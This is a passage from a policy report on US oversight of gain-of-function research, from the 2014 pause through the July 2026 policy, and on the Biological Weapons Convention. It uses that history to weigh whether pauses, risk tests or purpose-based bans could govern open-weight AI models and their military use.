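The referral step was the weak point. By September 2022 HHS had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from one NIH institute. It approved two bird flu projects that had been on hold since 2014. It recommended extra safety measures for the third, which the NIH funded after the researchers changed their methods to avoid producing an enhanced pathogen. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) puts the total at four by July 2025. According to HHS's public summary, researchers modified three of the four projects or removed parts of them, and the fourth received no money.

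On one reading of this record, review changed or stopped every project it reached, which is a better result than critics usually acknowledge. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) says the panel let almost everything through unmodified, but HHS's summary contradicts this. On another reading, four projects is suspiciously few. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the government's DURC list. Few of these would have involved making a pathogen more dangerous, so the comparison proves little, but nobody outside the funding agencies can check how many projects the agencies should have referred.

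In 2023 GAO blamed the phrase "reasonably anticipated," which HHS had never explained. One expert told GAO that some people would take it to mean more likely than not, while others would wait until they were certain. Officials at HHS and the CDC agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials said it was clear enough, although the institute that made all the referrals had written its own guidance on applying it. HHS also kept the names and qualifications of its reviewers secret, partly because staff had received threats, so GAO could not tell whether the reviewers had the right expertise. As of December 2025 HHS had not acted on GAO's recommendations.

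The NSABB (2023), which the government had asked to evaluate the same framework, thought the framework's scope was too narrow. The board wanted reviewers to see any proposed research that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, even if the starting pathogen was not. It also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine research. The final version of its report went to the health secretary in March.

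### The arguments for and against the pause

Lipsitch had welcomed the pause as "really excellent news", and three years later he called the framework that came out of it "a small step forward". The case for the pause rests mainly on that small step. Before 2014 the United States had a special funding review for bird flu experiments and nothing similar for coronaviruses. The White House made the release of money depend on a new policy, which gave scientists who wanted to resume their work a reason to help write one. Collins, who had defended the research throughout, meant to reassure when he described the result as "just a way of regularizing the process", but this is also a fair description of what the pause achieved.

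Fouchier doubted that the study would help, telling NPR that whatever figures the analysts produced, "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere." The history of P3CO partly supports him, since officials still had to make that call and disagreed about how. The delay was also a drawback. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB when the pause ended, said in NPR's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) that he feared the pause "may have delayed vital research".

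Critics on both sides noted that the pause had limited reach because it stopped only federal funding. Lipsitch wanted it to cover privately funded experiments too, and some virologists expected the work to move to laboratories abroad. The pause did affect foreign laboratories that relied on US federal funding. Fouchier's NIH-funded experiments in Rotterdam stayed on hold for several years, and he was among those who welcomed the end of the pause. Laboratories in any country could still do the work with other funding.

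### The second stop, in 2025

The Covid-19 pandemic turned a specialist debate over gain-of-function research into a political one. Some people believe that the virus came from such research in Wuhan. GAO reviewed the literature and found no outbreak definitively traced to this kind of work, although one of the eight experts it interviewed considered the link to Covid-19 proven beyond reasonable doubt. Several health officials President Trump appointed in 2025 also suspected such a link.

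On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a new policy. The order defined this research more broadly than the 2014 pause had. It also ended funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern". Jay Bhattacharya, the new director of the NIH, said at the signing that "the conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics". Within two days the NIH stopped considering new awards for the research, and in June it announced that it would suspend existing ones.

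In July the NIH named 40 suspended projects. Ebright and other supporters of the order were dismayed, because many of the projects involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Ebright said the NIH staff responsible for virology had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own grants, and that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list. Nobody has published an independent count, but the list still shows how much a pause depends on the people who apply the definition. A suspension that misses most of the disputed work takes funding from unrelated researchers and does little to protect the public.

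The White House then missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had advised the NIH on drafts until it dismissed him in August, told Britschgi that he saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the disputes he had seen were over how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could "bypass the whole process on national security grounds". The replacement appeared in July 2026, almost eleven months late. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects the agency had flagged would still stay on hold until it had written rules for applying the policy.

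Each of the three halts ran far beyond its planned length. Researchers thought they needed 60 days in 2012, the Obama administration allowed a year in 2014, and the Trump administration gave itself 120 days in 2025. Agreeing on the conditions for restarting funding is much harder than stopping it, so a short pause on another technology will probably also run long.

### Could a government pause the release of open models?

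The 2014 pause worked because the government that wanted it was also paying for the research. A similar pause on publishing the weights of powerful AI models would give officials time to study the risks, including military repurposing by a rival, before the next release. But companies pay for most leading open models themselves, so no agency has a grant to withhold. A government would need legal power over publication, and in the United States a developer would probably challenge such an order as a restriction on speech. The government could attach conditions to its own contracts, but those wouldn't bind a company that doesn't want the contracts.

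A pause on open model releases would also harm more people than the 2014 pause, which affected a few research groups and whoever might have benefited from their findings. It would hurt developers whose business depends on openness, as well as universities, small firms and hospitals that run models on their own computers to keep data private. Companies that sell access to closed models would lose nothing and might gain customers, so their support for a pause would be weak evidence that it was needed.

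An American pause on open models would be enforceable only within the United States. The NIH could hold up a Dutch laboratory's work because it funded that work, but the US government doesn't fund the open models that Chinese companies release and has no comparable leverage over them. Moving a banned biology experiment abroad takes a suitable laboratory, trained staff and years of work, whereas someone who can't get a new American model can download a foreign one the same day. A pause would therefore do little to keep open models from the Chinese military, which could use Chinese ones.

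The 2014 pause let an agency head exempt research that was urgently necessary for national security, which made sense for work on vaccines. For open models, a similar exemption would not restrict the government's own military repurposing, but a pause without one would have little chance of adoption.

The best-known proposals for an AI pause would apply to open and closed developers alike. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 the institute backed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely. American policy on open models has gone the other way. The NTIA's 2024 report recommended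 monitoring them rather than restricting them, which is similar to keeping the 2014 policy's study without its funding pause. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release more open models.

The closest thing to a pause on an open release in 2025 came in July, when OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. It released the model in August. The delay resembles the voluntary halt of 2012, but it was much shorter and bound only OpenAI.

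A pause also could not affect weights that people have already downloaded. The 2014 pause did not recall any viruses either, but those were in a few known, guarded laboratories. If every developer stopped releasing weights, a military laboratory with a copy of an open model could keep using it but would miss the next generation. The delay would matter more to an army that could not train a good model itself than to one whose country has a strong AI industry.

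## Review by institutions and funders, from a list to a risk test

The pauses of 2014 and 2025 interrupted a permanent system of review. Since 2012 the US government has expected researchers, their institutions and funding agencies to identify dangerous projects case by case, and to change or stop them. Officials based the system on the NSABB's 2007 definition of DURC. They have since changed how reviewers recognise these projects, most sharply in July 2026, when a broad test of risk replaced a list of pathogens. They have enforced every version by threatening to withhold federal money.

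### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The March 2012 policy required funding agencies to review the life-science projects they were supporting or considering and identify those that met three conditions. First, the project had to involve one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu. Second, it had to be reasonably likely to have one of seven effects: making the agent more harmful, weakening immunity or a vaccine against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing which hosts it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, or recreating an extinct agent. Third, it had to meet the definition of DURC, which depended on whether someone could directly misapply the results.

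When an agency found such a project, it worked out a plan with the institution to reduce the risk, for example by tightening security or changing the experiment. If no plan was good enough, the agency could classify the work, withdraw the money or ask the researchers to redact their paper.

A second policy, issued in September 2014 and in force a year later, made institutions responsible for the first review. The principal investigator, who leads the project, had to tell the institution about any work with a listed agent. An institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members, then decided whether the work could have one of the seven effects and whether it counted as DURC. If it did, the institution had 30 days to tell the funding agency and 90 days to send a draft plan for reducing the risk. The agency had 60 days to finalize the plan, and the committee reviewed it at least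 once a year.

This policy required an institution that took federal money for any life-science research to apply the procedure to all its work with the listed agents, including projects that a company or charity paid for. A university therefore could not avoid review by moving a risky experiment to a private budget.

Investigators could easily tell whether their work involved one of the 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium. They had the most to lose from a review, but the list left them little room to argue. Judgement was needed only at the next step, when the committee took over. But the list included no coronaviruses, so a project to make one more contagious fell outside the DURC rules, however dangerous the result. The government handled such projects separately, under the 2014 pause and then the P3CO framework.

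It is hard to find out how many projects this system flagged, because agencies reported their totals to the White House and neither policy required them to publish the figures. NIH officials told GAO that 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involved listed agents. Reviewers would have picked DURC projects from that pool, so the number flagged must have been smaller. Without the actual number, nobody outside government can say whether committees at different universities applied the same standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* includes among its options for Congress a federal policy to align oversight across agencies and give institutions a consistent process, which suggests that institutions did not have one.

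### The 2024 policy and its advice on computer models

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the DURC rules and P3CO into one policy with two categories. The lower category covered nine kinds of result instead of seven, and many more agents than the old 15, including every federally regulated "select agent". The higher category covered research that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, and these projects also needed review by the federal department funding them.

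Universities worried about the work involved. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research universities, joined the American Biological Safety Association in taking questions and concerns to the NIH and the White House science office. Institutions were especially anxious to see the NIH's plan for applying the policy, because the NIH funds most of the research it covered. Biosafety staff who discussed the policy found it long, repetitive and hard to interpret, with key terms undefined or used inconsistently. They did not know what a plan for reducing risk should contain or how inspections would work. They also feared uneven oversight, because the policy applied only to federally funded research.

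These complaints came from people who would have had to do the extra work, and they do not measure how much there was. But the complaint about undefined terms deserves weight, because GAO had found the same problem in P3CO a year earlier.

The 2024 policy also dealt with research done entirely on computers (in silico research). It encouraged institutions to watch for models that could directly help someone design a pathogen with pandemic potential or a new biological agent, and to reduce the risks. This was voluntary, so a laboratory would not have lost a grant for ignoring the advice.

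Nobody found out how well the policy worked, because President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect.

### The steps of the July 2026 policy

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the White House guidance behind P3CO. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026) as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

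The policy defines that research by seven outcomes, almost the same as the seven in 2012. It no longer lists agents, and instead covers any microorganism, infectious material or component of one that can cause disease or other harm in a living thing, damage food, water or equipment, or harm natural resources. Research counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Those can include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, trade losses in an important farm commodity, or an information hazard, meaning harm from knowledge getting out.

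In 2012 an experiment on the list led to a review, after which the work could usually go ahead under a plan to reduce risk. The government now will not fund such an experiment. It can fund a project that only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, classed as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, if outside reviewers find that the project doesn't meet the definition of the banned kind. A plan to reduce risk must therefore change the experiment until it no longer threatens to produce the outcome, whereas P3CO reviewers could accept a danger that they thought the benefits justified.

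The principal investigator must decide before applying for a grant whether the project falls into either class and attest to the answer in writing. If the project might, the investigator and the institutional review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. They add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk if an agency is seriously considering the proposal. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

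The agency checks the attestations and sends proposals in the potential class to a single review body for the whole government. That body should give its recommendation within 90 days, "to the extent practicable". The government must name the body's members, who must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish a report each year. This is more open than the P3CO process, in which HHS kept reviewers' names secret. The policy describes the body as "independent third-party", which overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It is independent of the scientists it reviews and, to some extent, of the agency considering the grant, which still makes the final decision.

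After receiving funding, researchers must keep checking whether their project has become a banned kind of research. If it might have, they must stop immediately and tell their institution and the agency within 24 hours.

The new review body may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous. Dangerous work can escape review under this system only if its scientists make such a declaration. Under P3CO, no outside body routinely checked whether agencies had failed to refer a project. But there is no minimum number of audits, so a review body with a small staff could do hardly any and still comply.

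A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one employee's violation as the institution's own. New grants and contracts must also include a term making compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money. One laboratory's false statement could put hundreds of grants at risk at a large university.

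Officials had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions and list the foreign "entities of concern". Neither the White House nor the NIH appears to have announced by early December that these deadlines were met. The policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance in its opening section but 120 in a later one, so an agency that missed November could claim to have until 16 January 2027. Institutions must have their review entities in place by the same date. The delay matters to scientists whose projects the NIH suspended in 2025, because the NIH promised to lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review body exist.

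### What the list did better

A list goes out of date, and a scientist can comply with it while doing plainly dangerous work on an organism that nobody thought to include. Fouchier had made this criticism of the European list, which omitted H7N9. The 2026 test closes this gap because it depends on what an experiment might produce, whatever the organism.

The risk test makes the first step of review harder for scientists. Under the 2014 policy, a scientist only had to report which organism was in the laboratory. The 2026 policy requires every applicant for federal life-science money to predict an experiment's results and judge whether they could harm society. It defines "has the potential" to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. This is an improvement on P3CO, which GAO had criticised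 for leaving a similar phrase unexplained. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates research the government will fund after review from research it will not fund at all, so two honest scientists could classify the same project differently.

Rules for AI models face the same choice. President Biden's 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model combined a minimum number of parameters with a test of what the model could do. Parameters are easy to count, but developers keep making small models more capable, partly by distillation, so a size threshold goes out of date, just as a list of pathogens does. A pure risk test would avoid this problem but create a harder one. A virologist can judge an experiment from the biology of the organism and the design of the study, but a developer judging an open model must predict what strangers will do with it after fine-tuning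 it on data the developer has never seen.

### The microbiologists' objections

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports criticism of the policy from Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, and Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules, thought the policy's practical effect so uncertain that it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gronvall was harsher, saying it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

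Nobody can show what the policy was meant to do, but its penalties could easily lead cautious researchers to report too much or choose another subject. A scientist can lose funding for failing to "recognize and report" a dangerous result that nobody anticipated. Flagging a harmless project delays it by some months, while missing a dangerous one may mean losing five years of grants. Previously, scientists had an incentive not to report, because reporting a project invited delay and keeping quiet rarely had any consequence. That may be why critics found so few virologists on the NIH's 2025 list.

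The critics' best evidence also comes from that list. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. If officials applied the new definition the same way, they would delay a good deal of ordinary medicine. The Chinese article also points out that the ban on recreating extinct pathogens covers the 1918 influenza virus, and that an NIH scientist has led such research.

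The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that the policy defines its categories so broadly that stopping research in them would hamper the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting domestic research (both quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a similar warning from infectious disease experts.

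The US government's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, including those that protect against biological weapons. A footnote directs reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to such products against the possible harm. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), adds that officials do not intend to impede basic or applied research or its publication. It describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones.

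This reply is only partly convincing, because a scientist filling in an attestation has to go by the definition, and a statement of intent doesn't narrow it. The old rule covered experiments that weaken immunity or vaccines only when they had no clinical or agricultural justification. The new wording drops that condition and mentions benefits only in the footnote. The guidance due in November could settle much of this with worked examples of research that is clearly allowed.

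### Computers, private money and national security

Three parts of the policy bear directly on whether anything like it could govern open models.

The policy exempts most computational work. Research that is "purely computational", including developing models and software and even designing new biological agents on a computer, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". If a scientist proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply. The White House evidently decided to control the physical step. For biology this is defensible, since a design alone cannot infect anyone and a broad rule on software would restrict much useful work. But the policy drops even the voluntary advice of 2024. In its place, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White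 House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as a new oversight body, but the policy gives it no task except monitoring.

The exception for entities of concern is the part closest to military repurposing. It follows the older, arms-control idea of dual use, because it depends on who takes part in the research, not on how capable the software is. The government counts research as involving such an entity if it takes place in a country of concern, or if an institution or individual of concern carries it out elsewhere outside the United States. A federally funded biologist could therefore lose a grant for developing a model jointly with a laboratory in China, but could publish the same model for anyone to download, including that laboratory, without breaking this rule.

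The policy largely leaves out privately funded research. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require legislation, an option left for a working group to explore. Institutions that take federal life-science money must look for risky projects that others have funded and report them to their main funding agency every year. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar procedures and warned that refusal may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracts. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* argues that the executive branch has a workable system for the science it funds and that only Congress can extend it to everyone else.

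An administration can impose conditions on funding without waiting for Congress, change them quickly, and apply them abroad, as it did to Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam. A funder can also review a proposal before the experiment begins, which is when Fink's committee thought review should happen. Control through funding works to the extent that the people who could cause harm need the money, as most academic virologists do.

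An agency head may request an expedited review of work that is "critical to national security" after consulting the White House science adviser and the national security adviser. The review should take no more than 30 days, and the agency must judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. This process is stricter than the 2014 pause, which let an agency head exempt a project, and more modest than the bypass that Bryce Nickels said officials had argued over in 2025. It does not permit the banned class of research. But the agency that wants the work decides whether to call it critical, and the review body may leave anything that might compromise national security out of its public report, so outsiders may never learn how often officials use expedited review.

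### An open language model in the 2026 process

Suppose an American company that takes no federal grants plans to publish the weights of a large language model. It trained the model on a broad collection of text, including some about biology and some about military matters. Staff have run whatever tests company policy requires, and an officer in a foreign army plans to download the weights when they are released.

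The process needs a principal investigator to make the first attestation, and the policy defines this person as the senior or key person seeking or receiving federal research money. The company's head of research has applied for none, so nobody has to sign anything. Each later step depends on this one. The company has no duty to form a review entity, no agency has a proposal to examine, the review body's 90 days never begin, and auditors have no negative attestation to sample. If the company did something reckless, the government could bar it from grants for five years, but the company never wanted those grants.

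Suppose the company also holds an NIH grant for work on protein structures. It is now a covered institution and must evaluate all its life-science research, whoever pays for it. Its lawyers would reply that a general language model is not life-science research, which the policy defines as research on the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products. Even if officials disagreed, perhaps because the company had trained the model specially on biological data, the work is purely computational, and the policy does not prohibit it. The foreign officer doesn't change the answer, because he will download the model only after its release and has taken no part in the research.

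Suppose Congress also passed a law removing the exemption for computational work and extending the policy to every American company. A review entity would then have to meet before release, and the company would have someone to sign the attestation. But the entity's members would be experts in the life sciences, looking for seven outcomes that all concern what a biological agent might do. They might notice that the model gives unusually good answers about pathogens, but they would have no reason to object if it was good at summarising intercepted messages or planning the movement of supplies, which is what the officer wants it for.

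The duty to stop would also achieve less with open models. A biologist can halt an experiment that is going wrong, and the material stays in the laboratory. The company could stop training the next version within 24 hours of learning about the officer, but he would keep the version he already had.

The policy could still cover a federally funded biologist who downloaded the same model, used it to design an altered virus and applied for a grant to make it. The biologist would have to attest, the institution would have to certify, and the review body might see the proposal. The policy can reach the biologist because the dangerous step requires a laboratory and a grant, whereas the officer can take his on computers that his own army pays for.

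## The ban on biological weapons and the legal status of military AI

American reviewers of risky biology research have never had to decide whether biological weapons are acceptable, because the Biological Weapons Convention banned them in the 1970s. By contrast, no treaty forbids an army officer from downloading an open language model to plan the movement of supplies, and the officer's government probably wants the model used this way.

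### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so governments could still stockpile them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states and describes the treaty as the first multilateral agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

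In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise never to make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it, justifies both the type and the quantity. The article names no organisms. A laboratory may grow a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine, but growing far more than any vaccine programme could need is evidence of a breach. Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that this wording also covers whatever biologists invent later, and members have confirmed that reading at every review conference. The American list of 15 agents, by contrast, left out coronaviruses.

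The drawback is that finding a dangerous organism in a laboratory proves little, because an inspector must still work out why it is there.

Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work. Enemark argues in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that "designed" refers to an object's features, regardless of how its owner intends to use it, so a rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets.

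The US government has taken a looser view of which equipment the ban covers. When Switzerland reserved the right to decide this for itself, the United States objected, holding that the ban applied only to items that could have no use except the forbidden one, or that their makers intended to be capable of that use. The International Committee of the Red Cross remarks in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that few items would meet these criteria. Most equipment in a biological weapons plant can also be used to make vaccines.

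### Research without inspectors

The word "research" does not appear in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* traces the omission to the negotiations. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents. An earlier British paper would also have opened suspicious work to health authorities and, on request, to international investigators. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text dropped the word.

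President Nixon's government renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but the memorandum that carried out the decision allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of these agents where defence required it. The United States had reason to want room for this research, because someone who designs a vaccine or a detector needs to know much of what an attacker would know.

In 1970, Leitenberg tried to find features that would separate offensive from defensive research. He concluded that observers could sometimes tell them apart, but mostly because they already knew or suspected what kind of programme the country was running. He later admitted that this reasoning was circular.

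The convention did not create a body to investigate violations. A member that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council for an inquiry, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. The Soviet Union took advantage of this almost at once. Harris reports that it expanded its weapons programme after the convention, until some 65,000 people worked in dozens of facilities under several ministries and the academies of science. Many worked at civilian sites that supposedly made medicines. Western governments learned the programme's extent only when Soviet scientists began to defect in the late 1980s.

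Ken Alibek, one of the defectors, wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's renunciation, although the Americans were destroying their stockpile and more than two thousand people lost their jobs. Enemark considers this disbelief a possible reason for the Soviet programme. It is one man's recollection, and Moscow may have had other motives. But the two governments could not reassure each other even about weapons that both had agreed to give up.

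Members spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the treaty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that a group of experts advised that declarations combined with site visits could deter violations, and that negotiations on a binding protocol followed. In April 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text that would have required members to declare their biodefence work and the civilian facilities they could most easily divert to weapons. The Bush administration rejected it in July. American government departments had long worried about inspectors seeing sensitive defence projects and about the effect on drug and biotechnology companies.

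Members have only an annual exchange of information, which they agreed to in 1986 and extended in 1991. Enemark found that few governments took part and that their returns were poor. Accusations therefore rest mostly on national intelligence. The US State Department found that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to keep their commitments, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, but no international inspectorate can confirm or refute the finding.

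Compliance and verification are again on the agenda of a Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but they still disagreed sharply about transfer controls because some governments want easier access to biological technology for peaceful purposes and others want to keep the right to refuse it.

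### The American projects revealed in 2001

In September 2001, a few weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects, which Brugger (2001) summarises in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb after failing to buy one that it feared was for sale. The Defense Department had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to learn how easily someone else could do it and whether the plant could be detected. The plant made only harmless substitutes for biological agents. The department also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, to test the American vaccine against it.

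Officials said all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Enemark tested each against Article I and found the bomb hardest to defend, since the treaty makes no protective exception for delivery devices. He thought the plant was questionable. The anthrax project came closest to being lawful, because it copied a threat already described in a scientific journal.

Government lawyers had disagreed about the bomb before anyone tested it. Some thought it legal as long as nobody intended to use it, while others replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, agreed with the second group. Enemark suggests that the American criminal statute may have misled officials because, unlike the treaty, it allows a "delivery system" for peaceful purposes.

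The United States had mentioned none of the projects in its annual declarations. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to complain if another country had done the same, and that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefence. European governments said nothing publicly. Leonard had expected little to come of the affair. He thought arguable violations seldom become big issues unless some government has another reason to press them.

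The United States continued to judge other countries by a stricter standard than itself. In 2005 the State Department cited published Chinese military studies of how microbes behave in the air to support its charge that China had kept part of a weapons programme. The year before, an official of a new American biodefence centre had listed the same subject among the centre's research plans.

### Why the purpose test has no military equivalent in AI

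Everyone in these disputes accepted that biological weapons were illegitimate. The United States defended its bomb by saying that it was not really a weapon, and the Soviet Union hid and denied its programme. Reviewers such as the NSABB could rely on the same agreement, so when they asked whether a paper might help someone make a weapon, they did not need to consider whose weapon it would be.

Most military uses of AI are lawful, and governments want them. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists some that states were already exploring, including threat monitoring, planning, target recognition and cyber operations. An army that uses a model must still follow the law of armed conflict, which requires it to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. But these duties concern how an army fights, and they do not make it unlawful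 to adapt a model for military use.

A review board for open models could not simply copy the question biologists ask. If it counted any military use as harmful, it would condemn its own defence ministry's plans. Counting only use by rivals would make it act as an export control office, and a board in the rival country would reach the opposite answer about the same model. In biology, even the expedited national security review in the July 2026 policy cannot approve research in the banned class, but military AI has no comparable class to limit exceptions.

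A purpose test would suit AI fairly well, because a ban on a purpose does not go out of date the way a list or a size threshold does. But governments would first have to find a purpose that nearly all of them were willing to renounce. The most likely candidates are narrow, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and would not cover the ordinary staff work that an army is most likely to want an open language model for.

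### What governments have agreed about military AI

International talks have mostly treated civilian and military AI as separate subjects, leaving a gap where armies adapt civilian models. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) describe this gap in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Diplomats largely kept the weaponisation of civilian AI out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, because military matters were beyond its scope. Meanwhile, the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) concentrated on what armed forces develop.

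The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes the same division. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators reasoned that national security belongs to the member states and that international law is better suited to governing military AI. Because the exclusion depends on use, the Act does not cover a downloaded model that an army fine-tunes for intelligence work, but it would apply if the army lent the system to the police.

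The EU AI Act exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, including the duty to document the model's acceptable use policy, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. These rules apply to developers and give EU regulators no authority over what a defence ministry does with the weights.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, in March 2024 and limited it to non-military uses. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva. Assembly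 resolutions carry political weight but do not bind governments.

The REAIM summits have produced longer texts, also non-binding, but have lost support from the countries that matter most. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

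The United States and China have instead made statements of their own. In November 2024, according to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

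Other governments would find it hard to hold either country to an unwritten agreement that only one side has described. The agreement also does not define "involved", so an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds could count as involved in the decision.

Agreements on AI address open models or military use, but not both. The Global Digital Compact counts open AI models among the "digital public goods" that governments should encourage, and the AI Act reduces some duties for their developers. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, the texts from The Hague and Seoul, and the published accounts of the Shenzhen talks do not single out open models. A promise of human control would in principle cover a downloaded model as much as one an army had built itself, but nobody outside the army, including the model's developer, could check whether it was keeping the promise.

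### Reading a rival's intentions

Governments that cannot agree on rules might still want to know what their rivals are doing. Hickey, who wrote his paper at OpenAI, argues that foundation models make this harder. He starts from the security dilemma, in which states have no higher authority to protect them, so each arms for its own defence and others may mistake this for preparation to attack. The danger grows when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Hickey adds that before that, they must know whether a system is military at all.

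How easily an observer can tell military AI from civilian AI depends on the stage of development. An observer can learn little from computer chips, because a cluster bought for climate research can also run military simulations, though large quantities of advanced chips can at least be tracked. An observer can learn even less from a model's general abilities. A model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports, and fine-tuning it for the second job is cheap. Weapons and other hardware are the easiest to identify as military, because outsiders can often watch armies test and deploy them.

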